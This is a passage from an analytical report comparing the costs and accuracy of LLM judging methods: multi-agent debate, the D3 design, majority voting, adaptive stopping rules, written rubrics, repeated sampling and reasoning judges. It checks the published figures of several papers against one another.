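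This is an easy saving for a single judge or a panel, because all the requests can go into one batch. A one-by-one debate is harder to batch because Bob's request must include Alice's message, so nobody can write it until Alice's batch has come back. Three agents with two turns each need six batches in a row, which take between six hours and three days at the usual speed, or six days if every batch uses its full 24 hours. If the agents speak simultaneously, the debate needs only two batches, which is manageable.

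The long gaps between batches also interfere with caching. Anthropic lets customers combine its batch and caching discounts, but cached text expires after five minutes, or after an hour at a higher price, and the next batch may not have started by then. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra launch* page lists an option to keep that model's cached text for 12 hours at two and a half times the normal input price.

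OpenAI's *Flagship models* page also lists intermediate options, with 30% off requests that may take up to two hours and 40% off those that may take up to eight. Six turns with two-hour limits would finish within 12 hours. That might suit a debate over the day's sampled conversations, though a single judge could get the same discount and finish within two hours.

### What debates have cost in practice

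The worked example uses assumed lengths, but measurements are available for a different task, answering questions that require several facts from a long text. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 300 such questions. They compared a single answer, a vote over three answers, and a debate. In the debate, two agents each gave an initial answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and then a moderator decided, making seven calls in total.

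| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per question | Cost per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | about 2,000 | 9 | $0.00044 | $4.42 |
| Vote of three | 3 | about 6,000 | 26 | $0.00133 | $13.26 |
| Debate | 7 | about 14,000 | 518 | $0.00319 | $31.94 |

The debate cost 7.25 times as much as one answer and 2.4 times as much as the vote. The first ratio is close to the one in the worked example, but for somewhat different reasons. Here the agents wrote only about 74 tokens per call, and input and output tokens were priced the same, so nearly the whole cost came from reading the source text seven times.

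Hu and colleagues measured only the output tokens. They estimated the input at 2,000 tokens per call, which leaves out the messages that agents read from one another. Including every earlier message in each call would have added roughly 1,550 tokens, or 11%. If output cost five times as much as input, the same token counts would make the debate about eight times as expensive as one answer. Both corrections make debate look more expensive. Caching, which Hu and colleagues did not use, would lower the cost considerably, because so much of it comes from repeated source text.

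A fixed message length also hides how much debates vary. Hu and colleagues limited each debate to 960 output tokens, but the median was still 15% higher for debates that ended in a wrong answer (547 tokens) than for those that ended in a right one (475). The spread can be much wider without such a tight limit. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several multi-agent methods on school science questions with Pangu-7B, another small model. Most questions took either 2,000 to 4,000 tokens or 6,000 to 10,000, but a few debates ran to about 70,000. Failures were concentrated among the questions that took more tokens.

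The agents seem to talk longest about questions they can't solve, so the extra spending may not go where it does the most good. At Sonnet 5.5's output price, writing 70,000 tokens would cost 70 cents, compared with 3 cents for all the writing in the worked example. Limiting message length prevents such bills, but someone then has to decide what counts as a verdict when an agent is cut off before giving one.

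Li and colleagues also tried reflection, in which a first answer receives one critique and one revision. It got 91.8% of the science questions right, compared with 90.3% for a debate among equals and 86.9% for a single direct answer, and it used far fewer tokens than the debate. The test involved answering questions rather than judging, and its 7-billion-parameter model is a weak debater by current standards. Still, one critique and revision may provide much of what people want from a debate.

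### Will falling prices settle the matter?

Falling prices are a serious reason to doubt that debate is too expensive. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, which lowered the cost of 100,000 verdicts from $4,350 to $870 for the debate in the worked example and from $600 to $120 for the single judge. With GPT-6 Luna, the debate costs $405 and the single judge $55. The debate still costs about seven times as much, but the difference has shrunk from $3,750 to $350. A company that needs 100,000 verdicts a day might well pay an extra $350 a day for verdicts it trusted more.

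The cheapest judge, GPT-6 Luna, may not be reliable enough, since it failed on most pairs of systems in Han and Kim's comparison with human voters. With the strongest models, debate still adds $28,000 to the cost of 100,000 verdicts. A price cut applies to every method, so a team could also use it to move its single judge to a better model, or to judge seven times as many items for the price of the debates.

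Longer outputs can cancel a price cut too. Many current models write out private reasoning before the visible reply, and providers charge for it as output. GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't let developers switch it off, according to TrustList. If each call in the worked example used 1,000 reasoning tokens in addition to its 250-token message, the cost of the single judge's verdict would rise from 1.1 to 3.1 cents at Sonnet 5.5's prices, and the cost of the debated verdict from 8.1 to 20.1 cents. Prices would have to fall by about 60% to bring the debated verdict back to 8.1 cents.

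The ratio between the two drops slightly, to about 6.5, as long as the agents share only their visible messages and not their reasoning. Caching would save about 17% of the cost of this debate, compared with 41% without the reasoning, because most of the cost now comes from output tokens.

Output per task doesn't have to keep rising. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes both models as getting better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Those savings may not carry over to judging two answers, where output length varies with the items and the reasoning setting. A team can measure it by running a few hundred of its own items through both methods and checking the token counts on the bill.

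## Debate under a budget: D3 and other later designs

The debates above run for the same number of turns on every item, so two answers of obviously different quality get as much discussion as two that are nearly equal. Agents also spend some of their turns repeating one another. Supporters of debate can reply that these faults come from loosely organised conversation. Debate might be worth its cost if every message had a definite purpose and the exchange ended once further argument stopped changing the verdict.

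*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026), published at the computational linguistics conference EACL, makes the fullest case for this view. Its system, D3, develops a design from *Adversarial Multi-Agent Evaluation of Large Language Models through Iterative Debates* (Bandi and Harrasse, 2024). In ChatEval's debate about stress advice, the agents drifted towards a tie. D3 addresses this weakness by giving each answer at least one agent that must defend it to the end.

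### How D3 reaches a verdict

Each advocate argues for one answer, whether or not it is the better one. A judge scores each side out of 20 on six criteria, including relevance, accuracy, depth and how well it deals with its opponent's points, for a maximum of 120. Five jurors can then read the arguments and the judge's feedback, and vote. The jurors are copies of one model with different personas: an ethics professor, an environmental activist, a business owner, a social worker and a technology entrepreneur.

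D3 comes in two versions. In **MORE** (Multi-Advocate One-Round Evaluation), each answer has three advocates, who all write their defences at the same time, in at most 100 words each. A further call merges each side's three defences into one before the judge scores them. Because the advocates don't wait for one another, MORE is fast for a method with so many agents.

In **SAMRE** (Single-Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation), each answer has one advocate, and the two advocates argue over several rounds. After each round, the judge gives scores and feedback, which the advocates use to improve their next defence. In the 2024 version, the debate ends when the judge prefers the same answer in two consecutive rounds. For example, if the first round is scored 92–88, a second-round score of 90–85 would end the debate, while 86–91 would lead to a third round. D3 also sets a limit on tokens.

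This stopping rule catches random error well, because a judge whose preference flips between rounds has to keep going. It does not protect against systematic error. A judge that wrongly penalises one answer for its style will probably do so twice, and the debate will end at the first opportunity with the wrong verdict.

### The results on MT-Bench

The main comparison uses GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and measures agreement with the human preferences in MT-Bench.

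| Method | Human agreement | Tokens per verdict | Tokens relative to single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 72.5% | 850 | 1 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 2,800 | 3.3 |
| MORE | 85.1% | 3,050 | 3.6 |
| SAMRE | 86.3% | 4,650 | 5.5 |

On these figures, MORE scores 6.9 points higher than ChatEval and uses only 250 more tokens. SAMRE scores 1.2 points higher than MORE but uses 1,600 more tokens, so MORE looks like the better choice for most uses. Harrasse and colleagues recommend SAMRE for high-stakes and ethically complex items and MORE for the rest.

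The D3 paper reports that 58% of SAMRE debates stop by round two. If all the others continued to a fifth round, the average would be about 3.3 rounds, 35% fewer than running all five every time. But a debate that stops in round two has already made at least six calls, four by advocates and two by the judge, before any juror votes, so early stopping lowers the average cost but still leaves it well above that of a single judge.

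Going from one juror to five adds 8.8 points, and giving jurors personas adds 3.8. The total, 12.6 points, equals MORE's lead over the single judge, so the jurors' votes may matter more than the arguments.

Personas add 5.7 points on subjective tasks and 0.5 on objective ones. That is plausible, since an activist and a business owner may value different things in a piece of advice, but neither role helps in checking a calculation. The choice of personas hardly matters, though. In a separate test on 120 items, ten random sets of five personas averaged 85.9%, against 86.1% for the chosen five and 82.7% for five jurors without personas.

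### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the problems in D3's published figures are small. The text puts SAMRE's cost at 4.65 times the single judge's, but the token counts in the table give 5.5. The text also has SAMRE using 42% more tokens than MORE, while the table gives 52%. The dollar figures imply a price of about $100 per million tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5.2's output.

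The token counts are harder to accept. The total of 3,050 probably leaves out most of the text the agents read, because it is close to the amount they would write. A full MORE verdict takes about 14 calls: six advocates, two calls to merge their defences, one judge and five jurors. That averages fewer than 220 tokens per call, yet almost every call has to include the question and both answers.

With the 1,500-token prompt from the earlier cost example and messages of the permitted length, MORE would need roughly 25,000 input tokens and 2,700 output tokens. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, this would cost about 7.8 cents, or about 14 times the 0.55 cents for one call to a single judge. D3's table implies a ratio of 3.6. Caching could lower the ratio from 14 to about eight if the developer put the question and answers at the start of every prompt.

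The accuracy figures have problems too. D3's agreement is 80.6% on one group of tasks and 80.9% on the other, and no mixture of those can average 85.1%. The paper also quotes an accuracy of 92% for early stopping, although SAMRE scores 86.3% in the main table. That 92% may be left over from the earlier version of the work, in which Bandi and Harrasse reported exactly this figure for SAMRE without jurors. Both versions used GPT-4-Turbo on MT-Bench:

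| Method | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 85% | 72.5% |
| MORE | 88% | 85.1% |
| SAMRE | 90% | 86.3% |

Between the two versions, MORE's lead over the single judge grew from 3 points to 12.6, mainly because the single judge's score fell. A different sample or a different treatment of ties could explain the fall. MORE's 85.1% in 2026 is no better than the single judge's score in 2024. The jury's effect also changed direction. In 2024, SAMRE scored one or two points lower with jurors than without them for all six models tested.

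D3's advantage over ChatEval also nearly disappears with Llama 3 70B, an open model. In Harrasse and colleagues' test on 100 items, the single judge scored 68.3%, ChatEval 73.1% and MORE 73.9%. MORE's 0.8-point lead over ChatEval amounts to less than one item.

The single judge may also have had a poor prompt. The published version asks for scores before the explanation, although Wang and colleagues' tests had already shown the value of asking for the explanation first. It also tells the judge to add up its own scores and not to "overthink". The judge must also rate how well each answer addresses its opponent's points, though a single judge sees no debate.

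Burleigh (2025), in *A test of the Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) method*, rewrote this prompt and compared a single judge with SAMRE on 500 MT-Bench conversations, using GPT-4o mini and no jurors. Agreement with people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, corrects for chance), was 0.364 for the single judge and 0.215 for SAMRE. This is weak evidence against debate because the posted code never passes the advocates' arguments to the scoring model. Both methods therefore scored with the same prompt and should have given nearly the same verdicts, so something other than the debate must explain the difference.

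A week later, Burleigh (2025) ran a second test on 300 conversations and added the original single-judge prompt to the comparison. SAMRE did better than the judge with the original prompt but clearly worse than the judge with the improved one. This fits the suspicion that much of SAMRE's published gain came from comparing it with a weak baseline.

D3's design is clear enough to copy, and its finding that structured debate beats a poorly prompted judge is credible. The reported size of the gain and the claim of low cost are not reliable enough to base plans on. A team that wants to use D3 would need to test it against a well-prompted single judge on the team's own items and count every token billed.

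### What D3's theorems assume

Harrasse and colleagues prove that the probability of ranking the wrong answer first falls to zero as the debate continues. The proof concerns the gap between the two answers' scores. It assumes that the expected gap converges to a true value that favours the better answer. Once the scatter around that value shrinks, the result follows almost immediately. If the gap settles at five points with a standard deviation of one, for example, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of a reversed ranking to

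(1/5)² = 4%

The assumption takes for granted most of what a sceptic would want proved. If a judge finds confident false claims persuasive, the expected gap could converge to a value that favours the wrong side, and more rounds would then make the wrong verdict more certain.

A growing gap in the experiments wouldn't settle this either, because SAMRE prompts the judge to "aim for your feedback to lead to more divergent scores in future rounds." The reported gaps are also hard to interpret. Harrasse and colleagues attribute gaps of up to 20 points in coding to clear standards of correctness, but the gaps in mathematics, where the standards are at least as clear, are six points or less.

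According to D3's other theorem, taking the best of several defences increases the expected gap between a better answer and a worse one. The proof relies on the better answer gaining more from extra advocates because its defences tend to score higher, but it doesn't always gain more. Suppose every defence of the good answer scores 0.9, while a defence of the bad answer is equally likely to score 0.5 or 0.9. With one advocate each, the expected gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. With three, the bad answer has a seven in eight chance of at least one strong defence, which raises its expected best score to 0.85 and shrinks the gap to 0.05. This could easily happen in practice, since one competent advocate may be enough for a good answer, while extra advocates give a bad answer more chances of a lucky strong defence.

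### Debate against a vote of seven

D3's main comparison does not include a plain vote among judges with the same number of calls. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison, though its debate still uses more calls than the vote. In the debate, seven copies of a model judge each item separately, then read one another's responses and judge again until all seven agree or ten rounds have passed. If they still disagree after ten rounds, the majority decides. The vote takes the majority of seven separate judgments.

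They tested four model families on up to six benchmarks, including JudgeBench and LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can identify the answer that follows the instructions. Debate was more accurate than the vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, less accurate in six, and tied in one.

| Model | Benchmarks | Debate better than vote | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 6 | +2.1 |
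| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 5 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (with its vision version) | 6 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 2 | −1.5 |

Across all 22 comparisons, the average gain is only 0.3 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the four models, had the best result with debate, rising from 77.75% to 81.83% on LLMBar. If debate requires agents good enough to recognise a sound argument, current models may benefit more than these did. But the standard errors are between two and four points on most benchmarks, so six small gains for one model aren't strong evidence.

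Hu, Tan and colleagues suggest that debate adds little on simple tasks where the judges mostly agree from the start. On BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, Llama scored 74.0% after debate, compared with 81.8% with the vote and 78.7% with a single judgment. The agents must have changed many correct answers to wrong ones during the debate.

The paper also includes a proof that debate beats the initial majority vote, provided that at least one agent starts with the right way of understanding the task. Each agent treats the others' responses as evidence and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But one good response can be outweighed. Suppose an agent starts with even odds, one response favours the truth by 3 to 1, and six favour an error by 2 to 1 each. The odds on the truth become

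3 × (1/2)⁶ = 3/64

or a probability of about 4.5%. The proof also assumes that the agents' responses are independent once the way of understanding the task is fixed, which is doubtful for copies of one model that have read the same discussion.

A further step treats the accuracy of a majority vote as the average accuracy of one judge plus "minor discrepancies". But when seven independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time, and that 17-point gain is the reason for holding a vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theorem with an opposing result, in which debate among identical agents doesn't move them towards the correct answer on average.

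Cost is another difficulty. Under the earlier assumptions about prompt and message length, seven agents debating for five rounds and reading the full history would use 175,000 input tokens and 8,750 output tokens. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, the verdict would cost about 44 cents, compared with just under 4 cents for the vote of seven. Many items would cost less because the agents agree sooner.

### Discussing only after a disagreement

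It is cheaper to collect separate verdicts first and start a discussion only if they differ. *CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, does this with different models as judges, including Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Mistral Large. The judges share their scores, confidence and reasons for up to three rounds. If they still disagree, or their verdicts stop changing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the whole exchange and decides.

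On SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that experts scored from one to five, CollabEval matched the human score slightly more often than the best single judge on relevance (by 1.8 percentage points), coherence (1.5) and fluency (0.1). On consistency with the source article, it matched the human score 48.2% of the time, well below Mistral Large's 55.9%. The mixed group still avoided the worst single-judge results, such as Claude Haiku's 12.6% on consistency. This helps because a team may not know in advance which model will do badly on which quality.

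These small gains may not come from discussion, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the unresolved items and none of the single judges in the comparison was that model. The agents also seldom skipped discussion, averaging 2.1 to 2.3 rounds per item, where a single judge's work counts as one round. This design would probably save more on pairwise choices, because exact agreement on a five-point scale is hard to reach.

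### Deciding when to stop

Ideally, a debate would end when more discussion is unlikely to correct the verdict. Hu, Tan and colleagues approximate this by counting, after each round, how many of the seven judges are right on each item. They fit a curve to the distribution of those counts and stop the debate once the curve has barely changed for two rounds. Debates ended after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after ten rounds.

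A serious limitation of the rule is that counting correct judges requires the right answers. It also sets one stopping point for a whole dataset. A team could use it on labelled items to choose a fixed number of rounds, but not to decide when to end a debate about a new, unlabelled reply. Stable votes can also be wrong, since by the second round on JudgeBench the seven judges had mostly become unanimous, whether right or wrong.

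*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. A program measures agreement after each round, combines it with the evidence from earlier rounds and stops the debate when the combined evidence crosses a threshold based on the error rates the user will accept. With both error rates at 5%, the evidence has to reach odds of 19 to 1. If agreement in one round were three times as likely when the shared answer was right as when it was wrong, three rounds of agreement would be enough, with odds of 27 to 1. But multiplying the odds this way assumes that each round adds independent evidence, and agents may agree in round three only because they read one another's messages in round two.

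Stopping a debate at the right time may not be enough without a good way to choose the final answer. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a moderator model to do both and tests each job separately on reasoning questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the debaters. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the moderator scored 72.0% when it did both jobs, at most 66.8% when it only chose the stopping point, and 62.0% when it only chose the final answer after a debate of fixed length.

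*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) offers a more direct guarantee. After each round, a program finds earlier labelled debates that reached a similar state and checks how often their answers were correct. It subtracts a margin for chance from that rate and accepts the current answer only if the result is high enough. The guarantee holds only if similar debates are equally reliable.

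It also needs a lot of labelled data. The method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(3.0 / 2k) for a single check at 95% confidence, where k is the number of similar debates. With 100 similar debates, the margin is about 12 points, so the method could guarantee only 88% accuracy even if all 100 answers were correct. Guaranteeing 95% would take about 600 similar debates, all with correct answers, and checking after every round would raise that number.

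## The case for one judge with clear criteria, sampled several times

Instead of running a debate, a team can give a single judge more precise criteria and average several of its scores. This addresses two common causes of wrong verdicts: vague instructions and random variation in the scores.

### Clearer criteria

A typical judging prompt lists general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and leaves the judge to decide how much each one matters. On a maths problem, the judge might credit a wrong answer for its depth. It may also weigh the qualities differently from one answer to the next. Feng and colleagues found that judges became more consistent when they first wrote their own rubric (a scoring guide).

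Written criteria seem to help most when there is a policy to follow. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, a rubric for each type of question. The safety rubric, which described a proper refusal and penalised needless ones, raised accuracy on safety questions from 84.2% to 95.3%. On ordinary chat, a rubric lowered accuracy slightly, from 95.1% to 93.2%.

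Results also depend on who writes the criteria and how. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tests judges of long research reports against human graders. Agreement rose by 2% to 4% when each criterion included short, concrete examples, but fell by 15% to 20% when a language model expanded the criteria.

A rubric edit that helps one judge can hurt another. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added examples and context to rubrics for student essays and scored each criterion in a separate call. On one set of essays, this brought GPT-4o closer to the human graders on all five criteria. With Llama 3.1 70B, adding the examples and context made agreement with the graders significantly worse on three of the five.

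Separate calls for each criterion cost more but can run in parallel. *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation* (2025) reports a 38% cut in waiting time in a small test with six criteria.

If a team rewrites a rubric until its judges agree with one another, the judges may still share a reading that differs from the one people have in mind, and the team needs human labels to detect this. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges clearly rose (Krippendorff's alpha increased by 0.069, from 0.577), but agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

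### Several scores from one request

Repeated sampling works because a single score is a coarse and noisy reading of the judge's opinion. Suppose that a judge, asked many times, would give answer A an average of 8.4 and answer B an average of 8.1. It writes only whole numbers, so A gets a 9 on 40% of calls and B gets a 9 on 10%, and otherwise each gets an 8. These are the chances of each outcome:

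| | A scores higher | Tie | B scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score each | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| Average of eight scores each | 88% | 8% | 4% |

A wider scale is a less dependable way to avoid ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared GPT-4o's most likely scores for pairs of answers. The scores tied on 17% of pairs with a nine-point scale and on 20% with a 99-point scale.

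Some providers let a developer ask for several independent replies to one prompt in a single request. The provider then bills the prompt once, and only the output multiplies. For a prompt of P tokens, replies of m tokens and an output price r times the input price, *k* samples cost

(P + k·r·m) / (P + r·m)

times as much as one. With the prompt and message lengths from the earlier cost example, eight samples cost 4.2 times as much as one instead of eight times as much. These are the costs at Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, with both answer orders and no caching:

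| Method | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|
| One sample in each order | 1.1 cents |
| Three samples in each order, input billed once | 2.1 cents |
| Eight samples in each order, input billed once | 4.6 cents |
| One-by-one debate, three agents, two turns | 8.1 cents |

If a provider doesn't offer this kind of request, the developer has to send the prompt eight times in each order. That costs 8.8 cents, slightly more than the debate, but caching lowers it to about 5.2 cents. Either way, the samples can run at the same time.

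A single call can sometimes give an average score without repeated sampling. Before a model writes a score, it computes a probability for each possible token, and some providers share these probabilities. If the model puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, the average is 8.4. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this average beat the single most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

Judging tends to work better when the model gives its score without explaining first. An explanation commits the model to one line of reasoning, after which it puts nearly all the probability on one score. In FairEval, however, ChatGPT did better when it explained first. Both results can hold if explaining improves a weak judge's opinion but hides how uncertain it is. Sampling several explanations keeps the improvement and still shows the uncertainty, but it costs more.

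### The test on RewardBench 2

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports the fullest test of this approach. Lail and Markham work for Composo AI, an evaluation company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but they have published their code and prompts.

The test set was 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark covering factuality, focus, maths, precise instructions and safety. Each item has a question and four responses, one of which is correct. The judge reads one response at a time, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 to 10. It gets the item right only if the correct response has the highest average score, and a tie for first counts as an error.

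Lail and Markham gave the judge one sentence of criteria for each of the five categories. For maths, they told it to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. They fixed all five sentences before collecting any results, so they couldn't tune them to the benchmark.

| Judge | Samples per response | Added criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
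| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | No | 84.8% | 1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |

Three samples give about two thirds of the gain from sampling. GPT-5.4 reached 77.3% with two samples and 78.4% with three. Smaller models gained more because they started lower and their scores varied more. With eight samples, GPT-5.4 mini rose from 64.8% to 79.2%, and GPT-5.4 nano from 52.3% to 71.4%.

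Sampling helped even with temperature set to zero, where eight samples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

Lail and Markham also tried two additions that weren't worth adopting. Showing the judge an example with its score raised accuracy by up to two points with one sample, but made no clear difference with eight. Using the large model only where the small model's scores varied, a form of cascade, cost more than eight samples from the small model and was less accurate. Combining nearly everything reached 82.6% accuracy at 6.8 times the baseline cost, no better than eight samples and one sentence.

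The best result is Haiku's 85.8%, but the paper's headline gain of 13.5 points compares it with one sample from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main results include no single-sample score for Haiku, so they don't show how much sampling helped it. The added sentence contributed only one point, which is within the margin of error. Haiku's two rows also cover 1,761 and 1,763 items, more than the 1,753 in the dataset, though a discrepancy that small could hardly change the result.

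The 1.3 in the cost column applies only if the provider bills the input once. Based on the published ratios, eight separate Haiku calls would cost about 2.5 times the baseline, which is still half the cost of eight samples from GPT-5.4.

The criteria were less dependable than they appear from the overall figures. With one sample, the maths sentence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on maths from 61.2% to 73.2%. The same sentence lowered Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 75.3% to 68.1% with one sample and from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight. There are only 183 maths items, but the eight-sample drop is about 25 of them, too many to dismiss as chance.

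The judge also received each item's category from the benchmark. A team that judges one kind of task, such as customer-service replies, has the same advantage because it already knows the category. A team with mixed traffic would first have to classify each request, and a wrong classification would give the judge the wrong instructions.

### How much of the gain is tie-breaking?

GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of items with one sample and 4.5% with eight. The scoring rule counts every tie as an error, so some of the improvement comes from the rule. The last column below estimates what accuracy would be if every tie were between the correct response and one other, and a coin toss decided it.

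| GPT-5.4 | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Correct after coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 81.9% |
| One sample and criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% | 83.4% |
| Eight samples | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 83.8% |
| Eight samples and criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 85.2% |

On this estimate, eight samples add 1.9 points instead of 9.8. But that is the least favourable assumption for sampling, since some ties involve three or four responses and others leave out the correct one. If *c* is the chance that a random pick from the tied responses is correct, the gain is

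9.8 − 15.9c

which gives 1.9 points when c is a half and 5.8 when c is a quarter. Within that range, breaking ties at random would have produced between roughly 40% and 80% of the published gain for free.

The share of plainly wrong verdicts rose from 7.9% to 14.0% because averaging produces a winner, sometimes the wrong one, on items the judge used to score as ties.

Averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, breaks ties better than chance. In a test by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.0% using its most likely score and 88.0% using the average. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the average picked the better answer 72% of the time. Ties had earned half credit, so breaking them at random would not have raised accuracy. The average's 22-point improvement on the tied pairs added 3.7 points to overall accuracy, nearly the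 whole gain.

Repeated sampling may help much less when ties are rare. Jayarao and colleagues had Qwen 3 4B choose directly between two responses, and combining three attempts improved accuracy by 0.9 points on average. It therefore seems safer to expect a gain of a few points than ten. The gain matters most to a team that uses scores to pick the best of several similar answers. A team that blocks any reply scoring below 6 has no ties to break, though averaging would still steady the scores near that threshold.

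### Errors that repetition leaves in place

In the example with answers A and B, averaging made the judge choose A 88% of the time. If B is better, the judge is now wrong 88% of the time, up from 36%. The same thing happens with voting. If a judge has a 40% chance of being right on each call, the majority of eleven calls is right only about 25% of the time.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare closely matched answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for the same question, and it took eleven votes to reproduce the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. The order of the answers varied at random, so some of this variation may come from position bias. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the 50-vote majority in a quarter of cases, which limits what stability across repeated votes can prove.

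Scores tend to differ more between judges than between repeated runs of one judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores from three judges varied two to four times as much as repeated scores from one.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, work out what this does to a benchmark. They had five models judge one another's answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. As with repeated scores, only the random part of the variance shrinks as questions are added. For a single judge's average score of GPT-5.2's answers, the random variance and the variance between judges come to

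(0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564) / 80 + 0.339 = 0.016 + 0.339

The numbers in brackets are the variation between questions, the variation between GPT-5.2's answers to the same question, and the remaining scoring noise. Removing all the scoring noise would reduce the total variance by less than 5%.

This overstates the problem for rankings, which change only if a judge is more generous to some models than to others. The judges did differ in this way. Qwen 2.5 7B came last when GPT-5.2 was the judge, with 6.09 out of 10, and joint first when it judged itself, with 8.02. In 51% of cases, one randomly chosen judge called five times per question put a different model first than the five-judge panel did. Zhu and colleagues compared the single judge with the panel's average and used no human labels, so the result shows how far judges differ but not which of them is right.

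### Reasoning before the verdict

A team can also pay for one longer reply, in which the judge reasons privately before it answers, so that it can check a calculation or trace code.

Jayarao and colleagues compared Qwen 3 4B with and without this reasoning. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation, while combining three attempts without reasoning raised it by 0.9 points and used three times the computation. With reasoning, accuracy on maths and coding questions rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. On safety questions, it reached only 87.7%, compared with 95.3% for the judge with a written rubric and no reasoning.

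*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with Qwen 3 models of three sizes. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where the judge had steps to verify. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes made the judge's decisions worse by leading it to consider irrelevant details.

They also found that it used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens, depending on the dataset. Jayarao and colleagues measured computation, including the work of reading the prompt, so the token ratio is probably a better guide to the cost in money.

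Larger models may gain less from reasoning. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of text and images, reasoning consistently helped models with 8 billion parameters. It made little difference to one model of about 30 billion and made another slightly worse on open-ended tasks. Long replies aren't always necessary for small models either. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, matched the reference verdicts 89.6% of the time when limited to ten tokens of output.

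Repeated sampling is expensive when the judge reasons before answering. In the worked example with 1,000 reasoning tokens per reply, three samples in each order cost 8.1 cents per verdict. Eight in each order cost 20.6 cents, slightly more than a debate with the same amount of reasoning. Billing the input only once saves little because nearly all the cost is output.

Lail and Markham switched reasoning off throughout, and they acknowledge that it might provide some of the same benefit as repeated sampling. If it does, a judge with reasoning on would gain less from eight samples, and each sample would cost more. It therefore makes sense for a team using a current reasoning model to test one verdict with reasoning first, then three, before paying for eight.

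### Judges trained for the job

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of good verdicts, moves the expense from each call to a single training run. A small fine-tuned judge can sometimes match a much larger general model.

Results vary widely between benchmarks. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that ArmoRM-8B, a specialised judge, beat the general model Llama 3.3 70B on RewardBench, 88.4% to 84.5%, but lost on the harder JudgeBench, 55.8% to 63.1%. The paper's own compact judge, trained with panel deliberation, beat all the general and specialised models in its comparison. That suggests a team might get some of the benefit of several viewpoints from one small model.

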